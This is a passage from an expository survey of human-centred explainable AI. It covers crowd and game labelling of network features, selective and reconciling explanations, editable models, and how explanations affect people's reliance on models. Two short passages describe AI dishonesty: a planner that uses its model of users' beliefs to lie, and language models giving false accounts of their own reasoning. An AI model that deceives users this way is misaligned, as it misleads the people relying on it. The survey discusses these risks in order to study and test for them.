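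Differences in wording can mislead an auditor as well as distort an evaluation. Someone who asks about "shellfish" will miss the images labelled "oyster" unless the program has grouped the two words. But the program grouped a lobster's antennae with network equipment, because it processed each word without its context. A knowledge graph with separate nodes for the two kinds of antenna could prevent that mistake if workers chose the node they meant.

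The level of detail can change which concept seems most important. When the researchers described the shark part by part, no part had a $V$ much above 0.65, while the background reached 0.74. When they combined the parts into one concept, "shark" scored 0.83. The network therefore seems to rely mainly on the sea if the parts are scored separately, but mainly on the animal if they are combined. Labels can also be too coarse. "Background" shows that something behind the animal mattered, but a developer who wants to correct the training pictures needs to know whether it was water or grass.

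Swati Mishra and Jeffrey Rzeszotarski studied how an explanation's level of detail affects its readers. They had people supply concepts for a set of images, then tested explanations built from those concepts in crowdsourced experiments. A balance between coarse and fine concepts helped people estimate what the model would predict. Asking people to estimate predictions tests understanding better than asking whether an explanation seems clear, though people could pass the test with an explanation that lacks fidelity if it agrees with the model's predictions.

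### A guessing game without the picture

People who describe a picture tend to mention only what it shows. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *EXP-Crowd*, designed a guessing game to collect other features too. It is a game with a purpose, which means that playing it produces useful data as a by-product. One player knows only that the answer is an animal. The other sees its name and picture, for example a zebra. They play as follows:

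1. The first player asks yes-or-no questions, such as "Does it have stripes?"
2. If the answer is yes, the second player outlines the feature in the picture. If the picture does not show it, the second player says whether it is abstract, as "lives in the jungle" is.
3. If the first player has found no features for several turns, the second player gives one as a hint.
4. Once the first player guesses the animal, he or she sees the picture and checks the other player's answers and outlines. A researcher settles any disagreement.

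The game is part of a proposed platform, also called EXP-Crowd, where researchers would set up games and teach the players about machine learning. The 2022 paper presents the platform only as a design, but the team did try the game with 30 people and two pictures, a whole parrot and the head of a crocodile. Six people simply described the pictures. Twelve played the game with questions about concrete features, and another 12 could ask about anything. The average numbers of features for the crocodile were:

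| Activity | In the picture | Concrete but not in the picture | Abstract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the picture | 3.67 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 6.50 |
| Game with concrete questions | 3.83 | 2.00 | 0.17 | 6.00 |
| Game with any questions | 0.50 | 1.17 | 3.33 | 5.00 |

Tocchetti and colleagues conclude that the game can identify more features than ordinary description. It did identify more features of some kinds, such as the crocodile's hidden body parts, but both versions of the game produced fewer features in total for the crocodile and the parrot. Each match also needed two people instead of one. With six matches per picture in each version, some of the differences may be due to chance.

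These features show how people recognise a crocodile, not how a neural network does, so they cannot explain a classifier's decision on their own. Tocchetti and colleagues suggest comparing them with what other methods find in the model. If players describing zebras keep mentioning stripes but the saliency maps mark only grass, the network has probably not learned what its developers wanted.

### Deep Reveal

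Tocchetti later worked on *Deep Reveal*, a game that does start from a network's decisions. *Interpretable Network Visualizations* (Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues, 2024) describes the game, in which players label what a convolutional network has picked out in a picture. Each layer of such a network passes many small filters over the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid showing how strongly the filter responded at each place.

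A layer has hundreds of feature maps, too many for people to label. A program therefore gives each map a weight for its contribution to the predicted class, using a method called Grad-CAM. It discards maps with low or negative weights, groups those that respond to the same region, and merges each group into one cluster map. If map $A^j$ has weight $w_j$, the weight and content of cluster $C$ are

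$$w_C = \sum_{j \in C} w_j, \qquad A_C = \frac{\sum_{j \in C} w_j A^j}{w_C}$$

Suppose two maps have weights of 0.2 and 0.1, and their values at one place are 0.9 and 0.6. Together they contribute 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.24. The merged map has a weight of 0.3 and a value of 0.8, which also gives 0.24, so merging does not change the total. Discarding maps does change it, and in the experiment the remaining maps held between 65% and 78% of a layer's weight on average. The explanation also leaves out any evidence against the predicted class, because the program drops all negative weights.

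The players then label the cluster maps:

1. The game shows only the part of the picture that the map highlights. A player who saw a whole football pitch might write "soccer field" when the map highlights only grass.
2. The player guesses what the picture shows from a random selection of the network's classes. He or she can reveal more of the picture up to five times, but loses points each time.
3. After guessing, the player types the features that helped. The game offers no list of suggestions, since a list could make players see things they would otherwise have missed.
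4. A program groups similar labels and gives each a score. It starts from how often players gave the label and subtracts 0.1 for each hint they used. A label that comes only from players who guessed wrongly counts for a quarter as much.

For example, if three players write "steeple" after using three hints between them, the label scores 3 − 0.3 = 2.7. If two players write "sky" without hints but both guess wrongly, "sky" scores 2/4 = 0.5.

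Bianchi and colleagues collected labels from 210 players, most of them computer engineering students. The network had classified 50 pictures correctly, and the program had produced 1,954 cluster maps from nine of the network's layers. A chart for each picture shows these maps layer by layer, with their weights and best labels. For one picture of a church, the chart lists "steeple" as the most important feature, followed by "cross" and "roof".

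### Labels that help the player guess

In the same picture, one cluster map mainly highlights the sky, but players labelled it as the steeple and the cross. Bianchi and colleagues explain that players are trying to guess the class, so their labels do not always describe the map precisely. A player mentions the steeple, even if only a little of it is visible, because it suggests a church and the sky does not.

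The scoring rules probably make this worse. A player who sees mostly sky and writes "sky" is likely to guess wrong, and the label may lose three-quarters of its value. A player who reveals more of the picture until the steeple appears will probably guess correctly and write "steeple", with a penalty of only 0.1 per hint. The winning label can therefore describe something outside the area that the network responded to.

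One wrong label can also distort the rest of the explanation, because the program merges cluster maps that share a layer and a top label and adds up their weights. If a map of the steeple has a weight of 0.3 and a map of the sky mislabelled "steeple" has 0.2, the chart will show "steeple" with a weight of 0.5. A reader will think the network relied on the steeple more than it did.

Some of this pressure disappears if people can leave a map unnamed. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) had five people sort saliency maps from a bird classifier into their own groups. The participants did not have to guess the species and could set aside maps that made no sense to them. To keep the number of maps manageable, the researchers added a small network that reproduced the classifier's score for each species from five features instead of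 4,096, with almost no change in accuracy. An explanation lists the names of the features that supply at least 90% of the evidence in favour of a species. Features without a name are listed as "other". An explanation such as "red wing patch, other" is less satisfying than a complete list, but it shows the reader that part of the decision remains unexplained. The five people found recognisable concepts in a large share of the maps and agreed with one another to a significant extent.

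Bianchi and colleagues checked some of their labels against the network, using the concept activation vectors of Been Kim and colleagues. For the class "tench", all five of the most important features raised the network's score, though "eye" raised it less than its weight had suggested. One of the five was "person". People often photograph a tench in an angler's hands, and the network had apparently learned to use the angler as a clue. SECA had revealed the same fault in another classifier, where human faces were associated with the prediction "tench" at a $V$ of 0.65. Labels from people can therefore expose a real fault, which a test on the network can confirm.

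### Opinions of the labelled explanations

In a separate survey, 165 people, 71% of whom had a background in AI, compared the charts with three existing methods. These were LIME, another feature attribution method called SHAP, and Grad-CAM, which produces a single saliency map without words. The survey also included a simplified chart that showed only the last layer, with one label per map. Participants saw four examples of each method and rated it from 1 to 7:

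| Method | Understandable | Useful | Trustworthy | Informative | Satisfying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chart with labels | 5.92 | 5.92 | 5.74 | 5.82 | 5.83 |
| Simplified chart with labels | 6.05 | 5.90 | 5.76 | 5.41 | 5.74 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.99 | 5.91 | 5.62 | 5.02 | 5.57 |
| SHAP | 4.95 | 4.87 | 4.66 | 4.14 | 4.18 |
| LIME | 4.80 | 4.96 | 4.56 | 4.00 | 4.39 |

The full chart was significantly better than every other method only on informativeness. On the other four questions, it did not differ significantly from Grad-CAM, which needs no players. The labels made people feel that they had learned more, but the survey did not test whether they had. Participants could not tell whether a map labelled "steeple" actually showed the sky, so their ratings measure how plausible the explanations seemed.

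The network had classified all 50 pictures correctly. People need an explanation most when the network is wrong, and it is not obvious how to label a mistake. If the network calls a lighthouse a church, most players will recognize the lighthouse and name its features. Bianchi and colleagues suggest using only labels from players who made the same mistake as the network, since similar features may have misled those players.

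The players' knowledge also limits the labels. Some could see a feature but did not know what to call it. Experts would know the names, but Bianchi and colleagues warn that relying too much on experts could make the network seem more specialised than it is. An ornithologist might write "alula" for a tuft of feathers that the network treats as an edge between light and dark.

### Reasons written by people

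People can also write explanations themselves instead of labelling parts of a picture. Chang, Harper and Terveen (2016), in *Crowd-Based Personalized Natural Language Explanations for Recommendations*, modelled their explanations on word-of-mouth advice about films. They identified each film's main topics and gave crowd workers quotations about those topics from online reviews. The workers used the quotations to write short explanations. A program then chose explanations for each user of the film website MovieLens based on the films that user had rated.

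In a survey of 220 MovieLens users, people trusted these explanations more than personalised lists of tags, found them more satisfying, and thought the amount of information more appropriate. These results concern people's opinions of the explanations and don't show that the explanations helped them choose better films.

The workers knew what reviewers had said about a film but not how the recommender had chosen it. Their text is a post-hoc justification, like the sentences that Musto and colleagues generated from DBpedia. It is written well enough to increase trust in the recommender, but it does not describe how the recommender works. If a bank hired writers to explain its refusals in the same way, applicants would receive persuasive reasons unrelated to their scores.

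People's explanations are more likely to be faithful when the same people make the recommendation. Someone who picked a film for its dialogue can say so. *CrowdLens* (2016) reports an experiment in which crowd workers helped to recommend films. Their suggestions were more varied and less familiar than those of a leading algorithm, and human judges preferred them. Some workers also wrote high-quality explanations of their choices, and the researchers built a model that could identify these accurately. The workers' stated reasons may still be incomplete. The physicians Clancey interviewed often could not say why they followed their own rules.

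### Images that people and classifiers both find doubtful

People can contribute to an explanation without writing it, because their disagreements show which cases are hard. Celino proposes comparing human disagreement with a classifier's confidence. Her evidence comes from light pollution research that uses photographs astronauts have taken from the International Space Station. Many show cities at night, but others show stars, the aurora or the astronauts themselves, so somebody has to sort them first.

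Celino, Re Calegari and Fiano (2018), in *Involving people in Citizen Science through game incentives*, describe *Night Knights*, a game for this purpose. It pairs two players at random and shows them the same photographs for one minute. They put each photograph into one of six categories and score points only when they agree. In nine months, about 650 players classified almost 28,000 photographs. The team then used the results to train several classifiers, which behaved much like the players.

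*Human Computation vs. Machine Learning* (Re Calegari, Nasi and Celino, 2018) compares the two ways of sorting the photographs and recommends combining them. A classifier needs people to label examples before it can start, but people are unlikely to keep playing for years. Celino reports from this comparison that the photographs on which the classifiers had low confidence were also those on which people disagreed.

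Knowing both kinds of doubt can help an explainee more than a confidence figure alone, because each combination suggests a different reason for caution:

| | The classifier is confident | The classifier is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **People agree** | The case is probably easy, unless people and classifier share a mistake | The classifier may be missing something that people can see |
| **People disagree** | The classifier may be using a clue that people ignore, or hiding a real ambiguity | The picture itself is probably unclear |

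If a classifier is only 55% sure that a photograph shows a city at night, a researcher cannot tell whether the cause is the photograph or the classifier. If ten people categorize the same photograph and five choose another category, the photograph is probably the cause, and retraining may not help. If all ten choose "city", the classifier probably needs more examples of that kind.

The match between the two kinds of doubt is less surprising because the classifiers learned from the players. If players put similar photographs into different categories, a classifier trained on their answers will be unsure about such photographs too. It may reproduce their disagreement without being unsure for the same reasons. A new photograph also has no human answers yet, so the system must either ask several people, which takes time, or estimate their disagreement from similar photographs, which could be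 wrong.

### Models in place of the crowd

Balayn and colleagues used crowd workers in 2021 because the automatic tools of the time were too crude. The program they tried outlined an ambulance as a single object and labeled it a bus, so it could not have picked out a cross or a flashing light. Software can now do much of this work. *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrugge, 2025) uses the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects and their parts automatically, to find the concepts in a classifier's images. In experiments, including studies with people, its explanations were more precise and reliable than those of earlier concept-based methods.

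Models can also put explanations into words. GPT-4 was already labelling neurons from lists of tags in 2024, and current models can describe a marked area of a picture in a sentence. Bianchi and colleagues expect that language models could replace the players of *Deep Reveal*. They point out that this would make the process fully automatic but less transparent, because one model that nobody can read directly would be describing another.

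A model could make the same mistake as the players. If it has to guess the class from a strip of sky above a roof, it may wrongly answer "steeple", just as a student might, especially if it is also given the network's answer, "church". It is therefore sensible to hide the rest of the picture and the network's answer from both kinds of labeller, and to let them answer "other".

When a language model explains its own answer, there may be no saliency map or cluster map to check the explanation against. The explanation can be false, as Claude's account of carrying the 1 was. Editing the model's written reasoning to see whether the answer changes is not a sufficient test, because *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* found that this method overstates the reasoning's influence. We may therefore have no more reason to believe a recent model's fluent explanation of how it reached its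 answer than a crowd worker's paragraph about a film.

Researchers can test such explanations by planting a bias and checking whether the explanations mention it. To test a model that labels an image classifier's features, they can put yellow dates on the pictures of one class, confirm that the classifier uses them, and see whether the labels mention dates. For a language model that explains its own answers, they can add a misleading hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation is incomplete. Even an explanation that mentions the hint may omit other influences that the researchers didn't plant.

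## Letting users select, question and correct explanations

Crowd workers and game players describe a network for other people, but the person who receives an explanation can shape it too. A mailbox owner who learns that the spam filter relied on "winner", "the" and "Tuesday" might ask for an explanation that leaves out words that mean nothing to them, ask why the sender's address wasn't used, or stop the filter from using "Tuesday". The first two requests change only what the owner is told, while the third changes the filter itself.

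### Showing the reasons a user finds relevant

LIME lists the words with the largest weights, whether or not they mean anything to the reader. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, added a step that predicts which of those words a reader will consider relevant. They tried it on a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. They trained the classifier on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it got 85% of new reviews right. LIME supplied the ten most important words for each verdict, and the procedure then went as follows:

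1. The user reads ten reviews and says which words matter for judging them. In one version the user picks words freely, and in another he or she agrees or disagrees with the words LIME has highlighted.
2. A program trains a small second model on these answers. It works from word embeddings, so it can generalise from a word the user chose to others with a similar meaning.
3. For each new review, the program greys out the highlighted words that the second model expects the user to reject.

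Nothing in this procedure touches the classifier.

In the first experiment, 118 people judged 20 reviews, half of which the classifier had got wrong. Compared with people who saw all ten words in colour, those who had given their own input found the classifier more useful and generally felt they understood it better, but found the task more demanding. Their judgements were not significantly more accurate. Those who picked words freely named only 11 on average, mostly positive, and the program then greyed out useful words such as "best". Those who reacted to LIME's words approved 52.

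A second experiment, with 161 people, replaced each user's own input with the majority opinion of earlier participants who had reacted to the words LIME selected. When the researchers drew the reviews at random, greying out words raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8%, and people accepted the classifier's wrong predictions 31.5% of the time instead of 44.4%. With the 20 reviews from the first experiment, there was again no significant improvement. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the sample, because two of its reviews accounted for many of the mistakes, but the benefit clearly depends on which reviews are used.

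Users probably benefited because the classifier's mistakes often rested on words such as "this" and "to". Greying out these words raised the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer from 35.9% to 43.5% in the reviews the classifier had got wrong. This gave users better evidence about the review, but not necessarily about the classifier.

The difference matters when someone wants to judge the classifier itself. LIME showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting". A reader who wants to know whether a post is about atheism will consider that word irrelevant, so the program would grey it out, which would make the classifier look sounder than it was.

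Lai and colleagues acknowledge this tension and give several replies. The greyed words stay on the screen, and where fidelity is critical, a designer can leave the original explanation intact and only mark the relevant words. A developer looking for faults could have the program pick out reasons that people find abnormal, which would put "Posting" first, though the experiments did not test this. Lai and colleagues also argue that selection is meant to spare people too much information, not to deceive them, and that people should control what they see.

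The last reply is the weakest, because users can't ask for a reason if they don't know it is missing. Stating how much the selection leaves out would partly fix this. If the greyed words carry 60% of the total weight, telling readers this figure would warn them that the verdict depends mostly on words they would reject.

### Fitting an explanation to what the user believes

An explanation can also start from what the user believes about the situation. This suits planning programs, which choose a series of actions to reach a goal, because they work from explicit facts about where things are and what each action requires, does and costs. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, compare the program's facts with the user's. A plan that is best on the program's facts may look foolish on the user's. The explanation is then the smallest set of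 corrections to the user's facts that makes the plan look best:

$$\min_{\widehat{M}} \; |\Gamma(\widehat{M}) \,\triangle\, \Gamma(M^H)| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi^*, \widehat{M}) = C^*_{\widehat{M}}$$

Here $M^H$ is the user's picture of the task and $\widehat{M}$ is the corrected picture. $\Gamma$ maps each picture to a list of facts, so the first expression is the number of corrections. $C(\pi^*, \widehat{M})$ is the cost of the program's plan $\pi^*$ in the corrected picture, and $C^*_{\widehat{M}}$ is the lowest cost of any plan there. Every correction must bring the user's picture closer to the program's.

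Suppose a hospital robot takes medicine to a ward by way of the lobby, and a nurse wonders why:

| Route | What the nurse believes | What the robot's facts say |
|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 3 minutes | Blocked by a shut fire door and by a spillage |
| Lift | 4 minutes | Out of service |
| Lobby | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Garden path | 8 minutes | 4 minutes thanks to a new ramp, but the gate is locked |

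The two pictures differ in five facts: the fire door, the spillage, the lift, the ramp and the gate. The program corrects one fact at a time and works out which route would then look best to the nurse:

1. With no corrections, the main corridor looks best, at 3 minutes.
2. Once the nurse knows about the fire door, the lift looks best, at 4 minutes.
3. Once the nurse also knows about the lift, the lobby looks best, at 5 minutes, and the search stops.

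The explanation is "the fire door is shut and the lift is out of service". The spillage could replace the fire door in this explanation, so there are two shortest explanations. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value such equivalent corrections differently, so counting facts is not enough to choose between them.

A short explanation can also stop working when the user learns more. If a colleague later mentions the new ramp, the nurse will think the garden path takes 4 minutes, and going through the lobby will seem wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation that still works whichever of the program's other facts the user learns. Here, it would add that the gate is locked.

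These corrections are faithful to the planner, since it chose the lobby based on the same facts. If corrections did not have to match the planner's facts, the search would find a shorter explanation. It could replace the two true statements with a single false one, telling the nurse that the lobby takes two minutes. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) devote a chapter of *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* to this problem and warn that a machine's model of people's beliefs can be used to lie as well as to explain.

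Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on people in a second paper, subtitled "An Empirical Study". Participants explained a robot's routes to a teammate with an outdated map. Most of a group of 12 described every difference between the maps. The researchers asked another group of 10 to be brief, and most of them gave only the fewest differences needed to explain the route. Another 27 people judged whether a robot's route was the best available. Those who asked for an explanation usually judged correctly, but the study had no comparison group without access to explanations.

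When the route was already the best on their own map, the 27 participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The method assumes that users can work out the best plan from the facts as well as the program can. Many participants could not, or did not want to risk losing points for a wrong answer.

A robot can avoid explaining by doing what people expect, but this can lead to worse plans. In the same study, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain. Plans that matched people's expectations needed no corrections but had an average cost of 16, and compromise plans needed one correction and had an average cost of 8.5. When the robot does what people expect, the user's beliefs, even mistaken ones, change its decision.

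The nurse's column in the table is also hard to fill in. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that an assistive robot cannot realistically know its users' beliefs, because the users would have to spell them all out, and proposes a procedure that does not need to represent those beliefs. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes how a system that can narrow the user's beliefs down to a few possibilities can give an explanation that works for all of them.

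### Asking questions and building explanations together

A conversation can bring out what the user expects. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats a user's question as an extra constraint on the plan. If the nurse asks why the robot didn't take the garden path, the planner searches for a plan that uses that path and finds none because the gate is locked. The nurse's question supplies the foil, so the robot does not have to guess it.

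Users can also give information to the machine. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that a robot and a person correct each other's understanding of the situation whenever the person interrupts or behaves in a way the robot did not predict. A nurse who knows that the lift is working again can tell the robot, which then updates its facts and changes its route. The paper covers only cases where each side's information is correct but incomplete, so it does not address a nurse who is wrong about the lift and sends the robot to a broken one.

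*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) observes that interactive explanations let users ask for counterfactuals, examples or contrasting cases but typically leave the model's reasoning fixed. YAI4Hu, which answered typed questions about a loan system, also left the system unchanged. Each answer to a user needs its own check for fidelity. A counterfactual is easy to test, unlike a fluent general answer about "how the system thinks".

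According to the ADR Association's *ENEXA*, the EU-funded project of that name aimed to have people and machines jointly produce explanations that people can understand, through conversation. The project also aimed to develop explainable machine learning for large knowledge graphs, and planned trials in business software, geospatial intelligence and brand communications. The description reports no results, so it is not evidence that the approach works.

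Suppose that, in Celino's radio example, John rejects the path to station X because hard rock is the only rock he likes. The system could then look for a narrower path, such as one showing that X has a nightly hard rock programme. If it finds none, it must be able to withdraw X so that John can correct the recommendation as well as discuss it.

### Choosing a model that people can follow

Nobody would need to trim an explanation if the model were simple enough to read whole. Many models may be accurate enough for a task, and some are easier to follow than others. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, used measurements of people to choose among them. They looked for the model $M$ that maximises

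$$p(X \mid M)\,p(M)$$

where $X$ is the data. The first factor is high for every model whose accuracy passes a threshold. The second, called the prior, usually expresses an assumption made in advance, for instance that small decision trees are easier to understand. Lage's team measured it instead. They showed people a model and a case and asked what the model would predict. The score is higher the faster people answer:

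$$p(M) \propto \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl(T_{\max} - T(x_n, M)\bigr)$$

Here $T(x_n, M)$ is the average response time for case $x_n$, and $T_{\max}$ is the cap beyond which a case scores zero.

Each measurement requires people's time, so the procedure tests as few models as possible. It first trains 500 decision trees and keeps those that are accurate enough. After testing one tree on people, it estimates the response times for the others from how similarly they use the features. It then tests the tree with the lowest plausible response time, which is the estimate minus the uncertainty. Suppose tree A is estimated at 12 seconds, give or take 1, and tree B at 14 seconds, give or take 5. The procedure tests B next, because B's lowest plausible time is 9 seconds and A's is 11.

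Lage and colleagues ran ten rounds for each of two tasks with machine-learning researchers as participants. Response times fell during the search by more than practice seemed to explain. The search ended with a tree that had the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and one that had the fewest features for predicting incomes. A designer who relied on a single rule of thumb could therefore pick the wrong tree for one of the tasks.

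The method worked less well with the public. In a pilot study on Mechanical Turk, workers' response times varied too much to guide the search at a reasonable cost. The score also has no term for wrong answers, so it could favour a tree that people misread quickly. The human experiments used only decision trees. For neural networks, people would read small trees that imitate the network near each case, and these could imitate it inaccurately.

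When the model is itself a readable tree, the explanation leaves nothing out, so the objection to selection does not apply. However, using a readable tree may reduce accuracy. Some trees classified every mushroom in the validation data correctly, but the search accepted any tree above 95%. A tree that is wrong about one mushroom in 20 is a poor choice for deciding which ones to eat, even if it is easy to follow. People's performance determines which tree is used, but users cannot change a rule they disagree with.

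### Rejecting a reason and retraining the model

In explanatory interactive learning, a user can reject a reason, and the system retrains the model to stop using it. Suppose a user of the newsgroup classifier marks "Posting" as a bad reason. The system can include every training post twice, once with the word and once without it, keeping the original label both times. "Posting" is then equally common in both classes and no longer helps the model tell them apart.

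Another approach adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_{i \in R} \left(\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

$R$ is the set of features the user has rejected. The derivative measures how much a small change in feature $i$ changes the model's output $f$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes this influence.

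Retraining can remove the fault, whereas greying out "Posting" would only have hidden it. But the classifier also relied on other header words, such as "Host", and might rely on them more after losing "Posting". And if the explanation was not faithful to the model, the user may correct something the model never did.

People's objections can also be mistaken. Lai and colleagues found that their participants tended to reject words that pointed against a review's overall verdict. For example, someone might reject "boring" in a favourable review, even though the word is a good sign that a review is unfavourable. The researchers therefore used random unselected words, instead of these rejections, as examples of irrelevant words. Such a mistake would be more serious in retraining, where it would teach the model to ignore a useful word, than in selection, where it would only grey the word out.

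Users can also correct a model through its training data. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for this called ConceptExtract. A developer marks a few patches of photographs that show a concept, such as a shadow, and a second network learns to find more. In one case study, the developer of a system that looks for lost cargo on roads could then check whether its mistakes were concentrated in shadows. When Zhao and colleagues adapted the training pictures to the concepts that caused trouble, the models consistently improved.

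### Editing the explanation

Chen and colleagues go further and let users rewrite the model's rules. Their system, CoExplain, moves between a neural network, which a computer can train, and a decision tree, which a person can read:

1. CoExplain trains a decision tree to imitate the network and shows it to the user.
2. The user adds, deletes or changes rules in the tree.
3. CoExplain converts the edited tree into an equivalent network. Each test, such as "the house has at least three bedrooms", becomes a pair of neurons, one for yes and one for no. If two tests with results $p$ and $q$ must both succeed, the network computes $\max(0, p + q - 1)$, which is 1 when both are 1 and 0 when either is 0.
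4. If the user asks for help, CoExplain trains this network on data. It can adjust only the thresholds, such as the number of bedrooms, or reorganise the whole tree. It then shows the result as a tree again.

The training in step 4 minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \lambda_b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} + \lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{topology}}$$

The first term penalises errors on the data. The second penalises predictions that differ from those of the user's tree, and the third helps keep the new tree's structure close to the user's. Users set $\lambda_b$ and $\lambda_t$ with sliders, so they control how far the new tree can depart from theirs to fit the data.

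In a study with 43 people at a university, one group could only read the rules, another could edit them by hand, and the third had CoExplain's help. To create a disagreement, Chen and colleagues trained the original network on one part of the data and gave participants a guideline rule derived from another part with different patterns.

| | Read only | Edit by hand | Edit with CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
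| Correct predictions of the model's output: incomes | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| Correct predictions of the model's output: house prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Correct predictions of the model's output: heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Model's accuracy on the original kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Model's accuracy on the guideline's kind of data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Average editing time | none | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

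People who edited the rules predicted the model's output much better than people who read them, but the groups were predicting different models. The editors had written many of the rules themselves, whereas the readers had a model that conflicted with the guideline they had just learned. The result is therefore stronger evidence that editing gives people a model they understand than that it helps them understand a model they have been given.

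Editing by hand lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points on the original kind of data and raised it by 22 on the kind from which the researchers had derived the guideline. They therefore knew that the guideline suited the second kind. A bank whose loan officers rewrite a scoring model can't be sure that the officers' rules will suit its next applicants. In an earlier exercise, most of the 14 participants preferred rules that made sense to them over a more accurate guideline.

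CoExplain's training can catch some of these mistakes, but Chen and colleagues warn that users may accept its suggested edits uncritically. Participants accepted about 90% of them. Editing takes less work than labelling new examples. In a simulation of the heart disease task, matching the edited models required labels for 148 cases, which would take a person about 16 minutes.

### Repairing a biased knowledge graph

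People can also correct the knowledge behind an explanation. Volunteers build graphs such as Wikidata, and their interests and assumptions affect which facts they record. In a chapter of *Knowledge Graphs Evolution and Preservation* (2020), a report from a summer school, Celino and six colleagues propose a four-stage procedure: collecting possible biases, analysing them, having people review them, and refining the graph. Reviewers accept or reject a suspected bias and decide whether anybody should act on it. Celino argues that they need an explanation of why the system flagged it.

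Suppose a graph records a spouse for 40% of its female scientists and 15% of its male ones. A program flags the gap and shows reviewers both figures. The reviewers might conclude that volunteers have neglected men's marriages, and add the missing facts. If the program flagged the small number of women among nineteenth-century chemists, they might decide that the graph accurately records a historical inequality and leave it alone. Reviewers need their own knowledge to decide whether a gap comes from missing data or from history, because they can't tell from the figures alone.

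Repairing the graph changes the explanations a system draws from it, but may not change the system's decisions. A recommender that looks up a path only after choosing an item would give a new reason for the same choice. A model trained on the old graph keeps what it learned until somebody retrains it, and some models, such as the film recommender that Raman and colleagues tested, hardly depend on what the graph's relations mean. Reviewers should therefore compare the system's decisions before and after a repair, because the repair may only make a biased system sound fair.

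## What explanations do to people's decisions

An explanation that makes a biased system sound fair may still please the people who read it, and some studies of explanations record little else. Researchers have four main ways of measuring what an explanation does for people:

1. They ask people to rate it, for instance on how useful or trustworthy it seems.
2. They ask people to predict what the model will output.
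3. They let people make decisions with the model's help and count the correct ones.
4. They count how often people accept the model's right outputs and, separately, how often they accept its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance.

These measurements can point in opposite directions. Suppose two groups of mailbox owners each review 100 verdicts from a spam filter, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. Only the second group sees explanations:

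| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the filter (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Right verdicts accepted, out of 70 | 56 | 63 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted, out of 30 | 6 | 18 |
| Verdicts accepted in all | 62 | 81 |
| Correct final decisions, out of 100 | 80 | 75 |

The second group likes the filter more and agrees with it more often, but makes worse decisions. It accepts seven more of the filter's correct verdicts but also twelve more of its wrong ones.

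Counting correct decisions can also mislead. If the filter were right 90 times out of 100 and both groups accepted the same shares of right and wrong verdicts as before, explanations would raise the number of correct decisions from 80 to 85, still fewer than the 90 owners would get by accepting every verdict without reading anything. The count would make explanations seem helpful, even though owners who saw them were three times as likely to accept a mistake.

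### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) relied mainly on ratings. Ten novices and ten experts tried three explanation methods in DashAI, a program for training models without writing code. At least 80% of them completed each task, such as producing an explanation and analysing it. Novices tended to rate the explanations more highly than experts, who wanted more detail. The study did not measure participants' decisions, and novices may have given higher ratings only because they were less demanding.

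People give good explanations and meaningless ones almost the same ratings. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports this finding from an experiment in which 1,058 crowd workers guessed people's ages from photographs. Most workers also saw a neural network's guess, and some saw a saliency map with it. Some maps came from the network that had made the guess, and marked mostly the eyes and the lines on the face. Others came from a second network, which the researchers had trained on pictures whose background brightness depended on the person's age. A third kind was random blobs near the edge of the picture.

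| What the workers saw | Average error in years | Rating of the explanations, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Network's guess | 8.4 | – |
| Guess and a map from the same network | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Guess and a map from the network trained on backgrounds | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Guess and a random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |
| Guess from an AI with a name and a face | 8.0 | – |

Seeing the network's guess made people more accurate, but adding a map of any kind did not significantly improve their accuracy further. Random maps did not significantly reduce how closely people followed its guesses. Calling the network "Pat" and giving it a picture worked as well as showing real maps. One worker who saw random maps noticed that the network was bad at finding faces, but added that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

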